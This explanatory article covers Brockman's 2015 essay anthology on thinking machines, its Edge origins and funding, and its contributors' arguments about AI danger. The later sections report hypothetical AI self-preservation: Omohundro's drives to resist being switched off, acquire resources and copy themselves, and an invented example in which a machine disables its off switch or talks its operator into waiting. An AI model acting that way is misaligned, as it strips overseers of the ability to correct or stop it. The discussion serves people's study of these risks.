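# What to Think About Machines That Think (2015), edited by John Brockman

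## What is the book, and how does its editor frame the question?

*What to Think About Machines That Think* is an anthology of 186 short essays about artificial intelligence (AI), edited by the American literary agent John Brockman. Harper Perennial, a paperback imprint of HarperCollins, published it on 6 October 2015 under the subtitle *Today's Leading Thinkers on the Age of Machine Intelligence*. The contributors are scientists, philosophers, artists and journalists, many from fields far from computing, and all answer the question "What do you think about machines that think?"

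HarperCollins lists John Brockman's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015) at 576 pages, 5.3 by 8 inches and $17.99. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue in London gives slightly fewer pages, with 26 preliminary and 541 numbered. A trade note reproduced by the bookseller Wonder Book describes a paperback original with a first printing of 50,000, so HarperCollins evidently expected general readers to buy it. The book was the second in its series that year, and Kirkus Reviews remarked that the previous one, *This Idea Must Die*, was barely off the presses.

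### Edge and its editor

The series comes out of Edge (Edge.org), an invitation-only website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. According to *John Brockman*, the site's biography of its founder, Brockman opened his literary agency in 1973, set up the nonprofit Edge Foundation in 1996 and launched the website a year later. He meant it as a home for what he calls the third culture, scientists who write for the public and so take over the job of the traditional intellectual. BuzzFeed News reported in 2019, after reviewing the foundation's tax filings, that the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, had been by far its largest donor.

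*Edge Question 02015* (2015), by the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, says that Brockman put a single question to the members of this circle each January from 1998 on. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, who wrote one of the 2015 essays, explained in an article collected by Edge that Brockman sends the question to about 200 people and posts all the answers on his site. Another contributor, Sheizaf Rafaeli, said he was told to keep his answer short. The answers were online by the middle of January 2015, and newspapers in Germany, Spain and Argentina printed selections by the end of the month. The book came out nine months later.

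The answers to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) total 131,500 words, or roughly 700 each, according to Brockman on the question's Edge page. Anyone could read them there before the book was published. For the book, he changed "What do you think" to "What to think", promising more guidance than a collection of opinions can support.

Brockman is also the literary agent of some of the people he publishes. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, a contributor, disclosed in a column of 22 January 2015 that he represents her, and Edge reprinted the column's opening with the disclosure. Brockman's son Max, who now runs the agency, also works with the foundation, according to Edge's *Max Brockman*, and the accessible-books library Bookshare lists the foundation as the book's copyright holder. This doesn't count against any particular essay, but an agent gains when his authors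 are widely read, so the book is partly a showcase for them, and its contributors are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

Brockman's interest in the subject was old and came more from the art world than from engineering. According to Edge, the composer John Cage invited the young Brockman to a series of dinners in 1965 and handed him a copy of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. Cage had also picked up from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan the idea that, because of electric technology, there was now only one mind, which everyone shared. Some of this thinking remains in the way Brockman asked about AI fifty years later.

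### The events of 2014

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He used "superintelligence" to mean a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He argued that such a machine could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. By June the press was also reporting worries about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

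The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had those remarks in mind when he visited Brockman in San Francisco that November and talked for an hour. Edge published the talk on 14 November as *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier liked the software but objected to treating it as a creature. His main example was machine translation, in which a program matches phrases against an enormous stock of human translations. The stock needs new material every day because slang and news keep changing, yet the translators who supply it get nothing for it. Presenting the service as a freestanding mind hides those people. Lanier therefore thought real AI would probably be less of a threat than fake AI was, and he called the fear of a machine takeover a "silly way of expressing anxiety" about technology.

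Brockman invited replies of up to 500 words. Sixteen of the eighteen listed commentators later wrote for the book, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but Lanier did not. In his introduction to Lanier, Brockman partly credited Bostrom's book with reviving discussion of the dangers of technology and relayed one of Bostrom's questions in its bluntest form: "Will artificial agents save or destroy us?"

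Then, in early December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Journalists were still repeating the line when they wrote about the book, as in the article behind Edge's *Book excerpt* (2016). Brockman's page of answers went up about six weeks after the interview.

### The prompt

On Edge, a prompt of about 300 words, signed by Brockman, appears above the answers. He begins by saying that philosophers in the 1980s argued over whether computers could "really" think or be conscious, while people now discuss how to deal with systems that many argue already exist. Two sentences on danger follow. In one he mentions existential risks, crediting superintelligence to Bostrom and borrowing the phrase "Our Final Hour" from the title of a book by the cosmologist Martin Rees about the hazards of new technology generally. In the other he quotes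 Hawking.

Brockman then writes "But wait!" and asks seven questions about the AIs themselves. What might they be thinking about? Do they want or expect civil rights? Do they have feelings? What kind of government would an AI choose? What kind of society would AIs build for themselves? Is their society also ours? Will people and AIs include each other in their circles of empathy? The question about a shared society is close to what Cage was telling his dinner guests in 1965.

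All seven assume, or at least invite the reader to imagine, a machine with an inner life and preferences. That is a good topic, but mostly a different one from Bostrom's. A machine that competently pursues a badly chosen goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything, and a machine that suffers may not be dangerous at all. The two topics overlap only in the parenthesis in Brockman's question about government, "What kind of government (for us) would an AI choose?" An AI in a position to choose a government for people has already taken a great deal of power from them. Brockman treats the choice as a matter of the machine's political taste and doesn't discuss how the machine came to have it.

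At the end of the prompt, Brockman tells the contributors "It's time to grow up" and asks them to drop science fiction, naming *Star Maker*, *Blade Runner*, *2001*, *Her*, *The Matrix* and the Borg. He also asks them to give Alan Turing and the other pioneers of AI "a well-deserved rest". He wants the question answered "this time with rigor".

Brockman understandably wanted fewer references to *The Matrix* in a couple of hundred essays, but several of the titles on that list are stories about machines turning on people. By excluding them, he removed the popular picture of catastrophe without offering a more exact one, though he had cited Bostrom's book a few paragraphs earlier. The ban on Turing is odder, because in 1950 Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of whether they can pass for human in conversation, precisely because the word "think" was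 so hard to define. Brockman's question brings the word back, and his ban excludes the standard way of avoiding it.

Many contributors wrote about the word "think." The classicist James O'Donnell points out that people say "I think" when they decide to go to the store, guess at the weather or believe they are Napoleon, and asks which of these a machine might do someday. Brooks borrows a term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and calls both "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words, into which people pack many meanings. He complains that observers who see a machine perform one task credit it with the general competence of a person who can do that task, and so badly overestimate it.

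Other contributors wrote about minds and rights. The opening essay, by the roboticist Murray Shanahan, addresses the question about feelings. It also opens the German translation, *Was sollen wir von Künstlicher Intelligenz halten?* (2017). Shanahan observes that several features of consciousness occur together in healthy humans: a sense of purpose, awareness of the world, the ability to bring all one's mental resources to bear on a goal, and the capacity to suffer. A machine might have some of these without the others. He argues that human-level intelligence requires awareness of the world, because it requires language and people use language chiefly to talk about the world. He sees no such obvious reason why it should require the capacity to suffer, which is the part that matters for rights. But he then questions whether the two can be separated, because it might be fair to say that a machine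 suffers if it has complex goals and something constantly thwarts them. He doubts that anyone will settle the matter before such machines exist, by which time it may be too late to decide against building them.

Some titles follow the prompt almost phrase by phrase. Moshe Hoffman's "AI's System of Rights and Government" suggests that contributors had seen Brockman's list of questions and not just the headline question. They followed his instructions less closely. Pinker mentions Turing in his first paragraph, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio titles his essay "'Turing+' Questions", and the AI researcher Roger Schank titles his "Machines That Think Are in the Movies".

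Brockman does not ask in the prompt how likely a catastrophe is, when it might come or what anyone could do to prevent it. He had printed the phrase "save or destroy" two months earlier but did not repeat it. The omission is defensible, because few of the people he wrote to had any basis for putting a number on extinction, and a loose question lets a primatologist or a novelist say something worth reading. But it also makes the answers hard to compare. When a contributor does not mention danger, a reader cannot tell whether that person thinks the risk is small or preferred to write about another subject, such as empathy, so nobody can count the essays as votes on the question that Hawking had raised.

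Contributors who cared about prevention raised the topic themselves. The contents pages of the German edition list an essay by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on how to prevent an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines) and one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "value-loading problem", the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match human values.

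### The preface and the sales copy

In the printed book, a short piece by Brockman titled "Preface: The 2015 Edge Question" precedes the essays. It is probably the online prompt or something close to it. In the German translation it fills at most two pages, 25 and 26, which have room for 300 words, perhaps 600. The title and length fit a reprint but do not prove one, since Brockman could have trimmed or reworded the text for print. The online prompt on Edge still matches the copy that the blog Boing Boing published on 21 January 2015 in *Very big thinkers ponder*.

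HarperCollins has sold the book with two different descriptions. The one in use at launch, which the Kurzweil Library, a technology site, posted on 9 October 2015, includes the phrase "the existential threat posed by superintelligent machines". The contributors it then names are an odd choice for that topic: Pinker, who questions the likelihood of a robot uprising; the novelist Douglas Coupland, on what people mean by humanness; Rees, who expects organic thinking to come to an end; and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suspects that the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence escapes human control, is an urban legend. The description doesn't mention Bostrom, Russell or Yudkowsky, who all have essays in the book.

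The other description, on the publisher's page for Brockman, opens with Hawking's warning and then turns to "others" who, "conversely", look forward to an age of superintelligence in which smart devices will vastly extend human abilities. The German publisher used the same contrast in 2017. The contrast is muddled because the sales copy associates superintelligence with optimism, while Bostrom, and Brockman in his own prompt, present it as the thing to worry about. The two views are also compatible, since a person can expect AI to extend human abilities for years and still fear that it will end in disaster.

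A copy of Perlego's page for the book stored in November 2025 has only this description. By May 2026 the page also had four bullet points, which most likely came from the publisher, since HarperCollins Australia's e-book page had the same four in June 2026. HarperCollins Australia's page for another edition still lacked them that month. Two of the bullets look like paraphrases of essays near the front of the book, Shanahan's on consciousness and Rees's on the future of organic intelligence. In another, headed "AI Safety and Control", the publisher invites buyers to "confront the debate on existential risk" and asks whether AI will arrive faster than people can build fail-safes, or whether designers can build in human values from the start. Brockman did not ask his contributors either question in 2015.

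## How were the essays chosen, edited and ordered?

Brockman selected the essays almost entirely by deciding whom to ask, since every written answer on the Edge website went into the book. The book's contents list has 186 essays, and Edge lists online answers under 187 names or groups of names. A name-by-name comparison shows that only Katinka Matson is missing from the book. Matson is an artist, the president of Brockman's literary agency and, according to BuzzFeed News, his wife. Her answer on Edge is a picture called "An AI", with no essay.

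The collection includes some essays that most editors would have been tempted to drop. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky's entire contribution, titled *It Depends* on Edge, is a two-sentence joke in which his opinion of machines that think depends "on who that person is". The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote three sentences, saying that he didn't believe thinking machines exist or are likely to exist in the foreseeable future, and that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant.

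Press reports give several different totals, most of which match a count of either people or online entries. The 186 essays have 191 authors, because three essays have two authors and one, by the founders of the AI company DeepMind, has three. Matson brings the total to 192, which is how many people Edge lists when it gives each a separate line. Maria Popova, one of the contributors, also gave 192 on her own site, The Marginalian (2015). Open Culture's headline, *187 Big Thinkers Answer the Question* (2015), matches the number of online entries, including the picture. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives 182 responses, which matches neither count, perhaps because the article went up before the last answers did.

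### The invitations

If Livio was right that Brockman asks about 200 people each year, more than nine in ten of them answered in 2015. That rate is surprisingly high for people this busy, and Livio may have been rounding the number of answers. BuzzFeed News counted more than 900 people on Edge's list of contributors in 2019. If Brockman wrote to nearly that many, most didn't reply, and the book's contributors partly selected themselves. Either way, he didn't choose among the answers, since he posts them all.

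Brockman mostly asked people he knew. Rafaeli wrote, in the column that Edge reprinted, that many of the respondents were Brockman's close friends, and a reviewer in February 2016 described the network as his "friends and clients". Gopnik disclosed that Brockman represents her, and Pinker is also a client, according to Scientific American. It is unclear how many of the other 189 authors were clients.

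About 25 of the 191 contributors are physicists or astronomers, judging by their biographies on Edge, and roughly as many work in computing or AI. Only about 30 are women, judging by their names. That is close to the proportion among Edge's contributors as a whole, 80% of whom were men, according to BuzzFeed News. An agent with different friends would have produced a different book, probably with a different balance of opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

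The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, recalled that the contributors had not seen each other's responses before submitting their own. So when two essays make the same point, one author is unlikely to have taken it from the other's answer. But the contributors also read and talk to each other. The journalist Rolf Dobelli (2015), in *Self-Aware AI*, credits Dennett with a point about people relying too much on AI, which he must have picked up from Dennett's writing or conversation. Some contributors had also just commented on Lanier's talk, and all had the same prompt. Agreement among the essays is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent judgments would be.

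### Epstein's money

In the tax filings from 2001 to 2017 that BuzzFeed News reviewed, foundations associated with Epstein gave $638,000 of the almost $857,000 that Edge received in donations. Publishing contracts earned Edge about $1.48 million from 2005 on. That covered the roughly $1.27 million Edge spent on its website, professional fees and other running costs over the whole period, but not the additional $706,000 it spent on travel, conferences and meetings. On these figures, the annual books paid for themselves, and Epstein's money made the events possible, including the "billionaires' dinners" where he met scientists and technology executives. Epstein's last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015, the year this book came out, and Edge held its last such dinner that March.

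Government files since made public show that Epstein was also in contact with Brockman about the annual question. *Jeffrey Epstein invited to coordinate Edge Question 2011 submission via John Brockman* (2025), a page on the unofficial archive Epstein Exposed, describes an email of 31 December 2010 in which Brockman sent Epstein login details, most likely so that Epstein could submit an answer. Epstein later proposed asking which scientific dogma stood on the shakiest ground, and Brockman (2016) replied that this was very close to the 2014 question. Neither exchange concerns the 2015 question. Epstein is not among the book's 191 authors, and none of these sources connects the donations with the book.

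### From website to print

Brockman or a copy editor gave some of the essays new titles. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld's *Yes, But* (2015) became "Really Good Hacks", and *Don't Just Think, Feel* (2015), by the publisher Timo Hannay, became "Witness to the Universe". Omohundro's "2014-A Turning Point for AI and Robotics" became "A Turning Point in Artificial Intelligence"; dropping the year was sensible for a book that would be on sale for years. Other essays kept their titles, including the psychologist Gary Marcus's *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015) and Andrés Roemer's *Tulips On My Robot's Tomb* (2015).

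The edits to the essays are small. O'Donnell's (2015) *Nobody Would Ever Ask A Machine What It Thinks* set out six numbered points. The printed version has the same six paragraphs without the numbers, and its new title, "Tangled Up in the Question", comes from the last one. Most of the other edits tidy the wording, such as changing "only makes sense if" to "makes sense only if".

Online, O'Donnell asks whether people could create machines that act without supervision in ways that prove "very good or very bad for human beings". The printed version omits both instances of "very", which makes the question less alarming. The editor was probably just cutting adverbs, since the book keeps the next lines, in which O'Donnell supposes that the machines could run amok and doubts that they will.

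The editor cut slightly more from Dobelli's essay, which argues that self-aware AI is more than 1,000 years away. Dobelli lists jobs that AI agents might do within a couple of decades, including doctor, psychotherapist and perhaps spouse, and online he adds, "We will achieve much of this". The printed text omits those words, so the list describes only what might happen. The editor also cut a parenthesis working out that a tenth of two billion years is 200 million, but left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

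Hidalgo (2015), in *Machines Don't Think, But Neither Do People*, wrote of humanity gaining "domain" over matter, which became "dominion" in the book. His "steam engines that produce numbers", a reference to the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage, became "engines".

Three essays are a small sample, and these three are consecutive in the book, so other authors may have had heavier editing. Edge has also updated its pages since 2015 (the economist Richard Thaler's biography now mentions his 2017 Nobel Prize), so the online essays may not exactly match the text Brockman worked from. Still, nothing in these three suggests that he changed anyone's argument. The free online version seems good enough for learning what a contributor thought, but not for quoting the book.

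### The order of the essays

The essays in the book aren't grouped into parts or under thematic headings. Brockman doesn't explain their order in his prompt. It differs from the order on the website, which is neither alphabetical nor thematic and may just be the order in which the answers arrived. The table gives the book and website positions of the essays at the beginning and end of the book, and of several by people who take the danger seriously.

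| Author | Place in the book | Place on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Murray Shanahan | 1 | 178 |
| Steven Pinker | 2 | 180 |
| Martin Rees | 3 | 100 |
| Steve Omohundro | 4 | 177 |
| Max Tegmark | 15 | 181 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 22 | 137 |
| Nick Bostrom | 44 | 5 |
| Stuart Russell | 125 | 96 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 126 | 179 |
| Thomas Dietterich | 132 | 110 |
| Sam Harris | 141 | 128 |
| Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind) | 186 | 186 |

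Bostrom's book had done much to prompt the question, but his place in the order was probably an accident rather than a snub, though Brockman didn't think of him as someone to put near the front. The first 43 essays in the book come from all over the website's list, and the rest follow the website's order, with some essays moved in or out. The first four people on the website (the writer Pamela McCorduck, the geneticist George Church, O'Donnell and the physicist Carlo Rovelli) are all among those 43. Bostrom, fifth on the website, was the first person left out of that group, so his essay comes 44th. The next two essays in the book were seventh and eighth on the website.

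Russell's essay also stayed roughly where it was on the website's list, but Yudkowsky's moved from near the end to directly after Russell's. This was almost certainly deliberate, since both men write about giving machines the right values.

The same comparison helps test the other apparent groups, which are otherwise guesses based on the essays' titles. If essays next to each other in the book were far apart on the website, an editor must have moved them, though perhaps not for the reason their titles suggest.

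The opening essays lean towards space and the far future. Of the thirteen from Rees to Tegmark, nine are by physicists, astronomers or a NASA scientist who works on solar system exploration. Hannay is none of these, but his essay comes 14th, and its title, "Witness to the Universe", fits the essays before it much better than his original title did.

The 24th to 30th essays are by people who doubt that machines can think, or can think as humans do. The first is "Machines Cannot Think" by the psychologist Arnold Trehub, and the last is "No Machine Thinks About the Eternal Questions" by the neurobiologist Leo Chalupa. Freeman Dyson's three-sentence essay is between them. These seven were scattered between 19th and 183rd place on the website, so the grouping looks intentional, although one title, the mathematician Keith Devlin's "Leveraging Human Intelligence", doesn't obviously belong. Church,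 who describes himself in his essay as a thinking machine made of atoms, comes immediately before Trehub, apparently as the editor's joke.

The 96th to 99th essays seem to share the idea that people and computers together form one large mind. They are, in order, by the musician Brian Eno, the computer scientist Marti Hearst ("eGaia"), Chris Anderson of the TED conferences ("The Hive Mind") and the computer scientist Alex Pentland ("The Global Artificial Intelligence Is Here"). Hearst's and Pentland's essays were already close together online, and an editor moved Eno's and Anderson's up from much further down. A similar group for the arts, near the end, starts with the writer Thomas Bass's "More Funk, More Soul, More Poetry and Art" and continues with essays by a curator, an artist and a playwright.

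The first 43 essays, a little under a quarter of the book, include both sides of the argument about danger. In the second essay, Pinker calls current fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy". Omohundro's warning comes two essays later, followed further on by Tegmark's "Let's Get Prepared!" and "We Need to Do Our Homework", by Tallinn, who co-founded a research centre on existential risk. After Tallinn and Church come the seven doubters, then Dennett on the Singularity as an urban legend and, a few essays later, Dobelli.

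That reader would miss Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky, Dietterich and Harris. The biggest loss would probably be the essays by Russell and Yudkowsky on machine values, which don't appear until two-thirds of the way through the book.

Few people read a book like this straight through, and the titles only partly help those who browse. A reader looking for essays on catastrophe can easily spot Dietterich's "How to Prevent an Intelligence Explosion" and Harris's "Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?" in the contents. But a newcomer couldn't tell from the titles that Bostrom's "It's Still Early Days" and Russell's "Will They Make Us Better People?" have anything to do with the subject. The e-book's contents list doesn't include an index.

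The book ends with an essay by the three founders of DeepMind. It is the only one labelled "Envoi", an old word for the closing lines of a poem, so Brockman evidently meant it as a farewell. The founders say that human-level AI is not imminent and will take a generation of talented researchers to reach, which should leave some time for questions about safety.

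## What does the book say about danger from advanced AI?

The book's contributors disagree about where any danger from advanced AI would come from. Some think a highly capable machine could cause a catastrophe unless its designers choose its goals very carefully. Others think this fear is misplaced, because machines are too limited to be dangerous or have no reason to harm anyone. Still others worry about the limited machines that people already use, and about who controls them.

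### Capable machines with bad goals

Russell's essay on Edge gives the clearest explanation of why a capable machine might be dangerous. AI researchers usually take a machine's goal as given and express it as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. They then work on making the machine better at finding actions with a high expected score. If the goal is a poor match for what people value, a better machine does the wrong thing more effectively. Russell uses the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might invent incredible technologies to turn all the matter within reach into paperclips.

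In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains why a machine that clever might not see that its goal is silly. He starts with the philosopher David Hume's observation in 1739 that writers on morality jump from what is to what ought to be. In modern terms, a mind's goals contain information that its picture of the world does not. Yudkowsky imagines one future with a civilisation of varied and mostly happy minds, and another with most matter turned into paperclips. For any mind that prefers the civilisation, one can describe a slightly different mind that knows just as much but prefers the paperclips.

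This argument shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky uses a separate example to argue that engineers are likely to build a machine with bad ones. Designers train a system on pictures of happy, smiling people, labelled as good outcomes. While the system is weak, it makes people smile, and the designers conclude that their method works. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The early tests didn't reveal the problem because the system couldn't yet do anything worse. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that designers may have to get the goals right the first time they build something smarter than themselves.

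Russell is more hopeful. He suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and works out what goals would explain it. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee learns that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. There is plenty of data, since people have written about, filmed and judged a huge amount of human behaviour. Companies that sell domestic robots and self-driving cars will have to solve part of the problem anyway. Russell also wants the machine to start out very unsure of what people value and to avoid risks, so that it consults them before doing anything serious. He thinks learning human values is probably no harder in itself than learning how the rest of the world works.

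Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of that and still worry, because a machine may know what people value, as it knows other facts about the world, without acting on it. Russell's cautious machine avoids this problem only if its designers manage to build the caution in. Russell also concedes that nobody knows how much more harm a small error might do as machines become more capable.

Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, argues that many goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour, because most systems will reach their goals more reliably if they stop people from turning them off, acquire computing power and money, and make copies of themselves. He calls these subgoals "rational drives" and expects systems to pursue them in harmful ways unless designers build in human values. He also fears that military and economic arms races will lead people to deploy systems too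 early.

Yet Omohundro denies that such systems would be impossible to control. Even if the whole universe were a quantum computer, he says, it could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key in the time since the big bang, so people can build defences that no intelligence could break by brute force. But intruders usually get in through a software fault or a careless person, which a strong key doesn't protect against. Omohundro partly grants this, since he calls existing computer infrastructure "woefully inadequate" and wants software that programmers have proved correct.

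In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) asks for precaution without making a prediction. His model is LA-602, a report in which Manhattan Project scientists investigated whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere. The precedent is appealing, but people who study AI have nothing as precise as the physicists' question and their equations for answering it. Tallinn himself says AI is harder to analyse because it can develop further technologies.

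Although Bostrom helped start the debate, he is tentative in *A Difficult Topic* (2015). He says there is little information about when superintelligence will arrive, that it could be the best or the worst thing in human history, and that some easy solution may turn up. He belongs with the worriers mainly because he wants talented people to work on control before the problem becomes urgent.

Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, also wants research to start at once, and complains about journalists who illustrate every article with a gun-toting robot. He thinks a machine could do harm without malice, just as people building a hydroelectric dam can flood an anthill without hating ants. He reports that most of the AI researchers at a recent AI safety conference gave better than even odds of human-level machines within their lifetimes, though people who attend such a conference may well expect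 more of AI than their colleagues do.

Harris, in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse*, shares the worry about control but thinks that even a perfectly obedient machine could bring disaster in ways that better-designed goals would not prevent. Its owners might become extremely rich while everyone else starved, and rival countries might panic at even a rumour of it.

Several of these writers knew each other's work well. According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), Omohundro, Russell and Tallinn were advisers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky was a researcher. Russell cites Omohundro and Bostrom by name. The agreement among these five is mostly agreement within one school of thought.

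### Machines too limited to fear

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, bases his case on what the programs of 2014 could not do. One program could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also tell where the baby is in the picture and where to hold a bottle to feed it. The program could do neither, and it could have mistaken a grotesque collage of baby parts for a baby. Brooks compares observers who credit the program with the person's wider competence to people who see a more efficient car engine and expect warp drive.

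Brooks's warning against inferring general ability from one good performance is still sound. But he also calls fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded", which depends on what later programs will be able to do, and he gives no premise about that. He says nobody knew how far deep learning, the technique behind the photograph program, would go, and programs now routinely outline the objects in a picture. Yudkowsky had also said that his concern didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon, so pointing to the limits of 2014 programs doesn't answer him.

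Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, says more bluntly that "there is nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of." He divides AI into attempts to copy human thought and attempts to get results through very fast statistics, and expects neither to lead to machines that create a new society. One of his examples of what was far out of reach is a household robot that understands the complaint "you overcooked that again". Statistics on a huge scale has since produced programs that respond sensibly to such complaints, though few of them can operate a robot that cooks.

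Norvig (2015), in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, accepts much more of the case for worry. He agrees that a system built to pursue the wrong desires will produce the wrong results, but he thinks this is true of every complex system, such as the US Constitution. Its framers made an error, and over 600,000 people died in correcting it with the 13th amendment, which abolished slavery. The example can also support the case for worry, because Americans could at least amend the Constitution, whereas a machine with Omohundro's drives would resist correction.

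Norvig also objects to treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He once spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he is pretty sure that thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't have helped. This is a fair reply to anyone who believes a superintelligence could do anything, but a machine would only have to outwit the people in charge of it to be dangerous. Norvig is most concerned that machines will displace workers much faster than earlier technologies did.

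### Pinker, Omohundro and the off switch

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) says people who imagine an AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Natural selection produced the human despot's appetite for power, and nothing similar has shaped computers. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but it does not supply the goal itself. He asks why a machine would want to disable its safeguards.

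The complaint fits at least one contributor, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis. In the passage MIRI excerpts, he expects thinking machines to be "ambitious, hungry for power" like their makers. The complaint doesn't fit Omohundro, who agrees with Pinker that goals are separate from reasoning. Pinker concludes from this that a clever machine need not seek power, while Omohundro concludes that its goals need not be good and that it may still seek power as a means to achieve them.

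As an invented example, suppose a machine's only goal is to label 1,000 photographs, and it scores one point for each. Its operator plans to switch it off at noon, when it will have labelled 400. Disabling the switch would take the machine as long as labelling 20 photographs, and persuading the operator to wait would take as long as labelling 50.

| Plan | Score | Score with a 1,000-point penalty for disabling the switch |
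|---|---|---|
| Keep working until the operator switches it off | 400 | 400 |
| Disable the switch, then keep working | 980 | −20 |
| Talk the operator into waiting, then keep working | 950 | 950 |

The goal contains nothing about survival or power, but a machine that picks the highest-scoring option disables the switch. Pinker expects engineers to add safeguards with the common sense they apply to table saws. The last column shows one such safeguard. It stops the machine from disabling the switch, but the machine now talks the operator into waiting, because nobody thought to penalise persuasion. The engineers could penalise that too, but they would then have to look for the next gap.

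The result depends on the numbers. If there is only a 2% chance that the operator will come back at noon, continuing to work earns an average of 988 points, and the machine does best by ignoring the switch. The result also requires the machine to represent the switch in its model of the world, have some way of affecting it, and plan ahead to raise its total. A program that just labels each photograph it is given does none of this. Omohundro doesn't say how closely real systems will resemble the ideal planner, or how strong their drives will be, so his argument doesn't fully support his claim about "most systems".

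Alexander Wissner-Gross, another contributor in MIRI's selection, starts from a similar idea but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. He expects intelligent machines to keep their options open and therefore to avoid destructive acts, which are hard to undo. This kind of reasoning can evidently support either conclusion, depending on what one assumes about the machine's situation.

Pinker doesn't explain why a machine would need a taste for power to get in its operators' way. He does discuss a related worry, that a machine might pursue one goal, such as commandeering energy, at the expense of human safety. He replies that progress in AI is so slow that there will be time to design precautions, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". The disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice and fix bad behaviour in time, rather than about machine psychology. That depends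 on how fast machines improve, and on whether weak machines show the same faults as strong ones. In Yudkowsky's story about the smiley faces they don't, and Pinker doesn't consider that possibility.

The two men also differ about the danger from malicious people. Pinker thinks an evil genius would need brilliance, loyal accomplices, perfect secrecy and a lot of luck. Omohundro points out that harmful goals are easy to specify and that someone could redeploy a beneficial system to pursue them. A villain who can use a machine that other people have already built would need far fewer of the things Pinker lists.

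### Limited machines with too much authority

Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, thinks alarm about superintelligence distracts people from a nearer danger, "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step towards it makes sense. People leave arithmetic to calculators and map-reading to GPS, and if a program diagnoses illness better than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. But people overestimate how much the machines understand and lose the skills they would need if the machines failed.

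The medical example doesn't quite support Dennett's point, because a program that diagnoses better than any doctor isn't acting beyond its competence. The danger arises when the program is given a case unlike the ones it can handle and nobody notices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, explain how this could happen. A program trained on millions of small consumer loans may judge new applications better than people do. If a bank then applies it to a few thousand complex businesses, or moves it from Britain to Brazil, nobody can say whether it will still work, because nobody understands how it reaches its decisions. For the same reason, a rejected applicant can't find out what to change.

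Ross Anderson, a computer scientist, worries about machines that work as intended but serve somebody else's interests. In the passage MIRI excerpts, he cites a psychologist's finding that four Facebook "likes" are enough, on average, to tell whether a person is gay or straight, so people can no longer choose what to reveal about themselves. His title, "He Who Pays the AI Calls the Tune", puts the responsibility on the machines' owners.

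These concerns don't conflict with the fear of superintelligence. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that people may eventually have to worry about superintelligence too. Dennett presents the two concerns as competing for attention, but he gives no evidence that people worried about superintelligence would otherwise work on automated medicine.

### Dietterich's four steps

Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the picture of AI programs reaching a critical mass like uranium. He thinks that an intelligence explosion could not happen by accident, because it would require a system to carry out four steps over and over:

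1. It conducts experiments on the world, since pure reasoning rarely extends knowledge outside fields such as mathematics.
2. It discovers simplifying structures, which act as shortcuts through problems that would otherwise take too much computing.
3. It uses these shortcuts to design and build new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process and produce still more powerful "offspring".

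Dietterich thinks that only the fourth step is dangerous and that the other three could bring great benefits. He knew of no system that had taken the fourth step. He doesn't assume that the shortcuts will run out, and he thinks regulations on automated design would be hard to enforce. He would therefore limit the resources that an automated designer can give to the devices it designs.

Step 2 looked hard in 2015 because computer scientists believed that the computation needed to solve "NP-hard" problems, which include many problems in planning and design, grows exponentially with their size. A shortcut avoids that growth for some kinds of problem. Dietterich thinks a system would have to find such shortcuts repeatedly, unless computer scientists were wrong about the growth.

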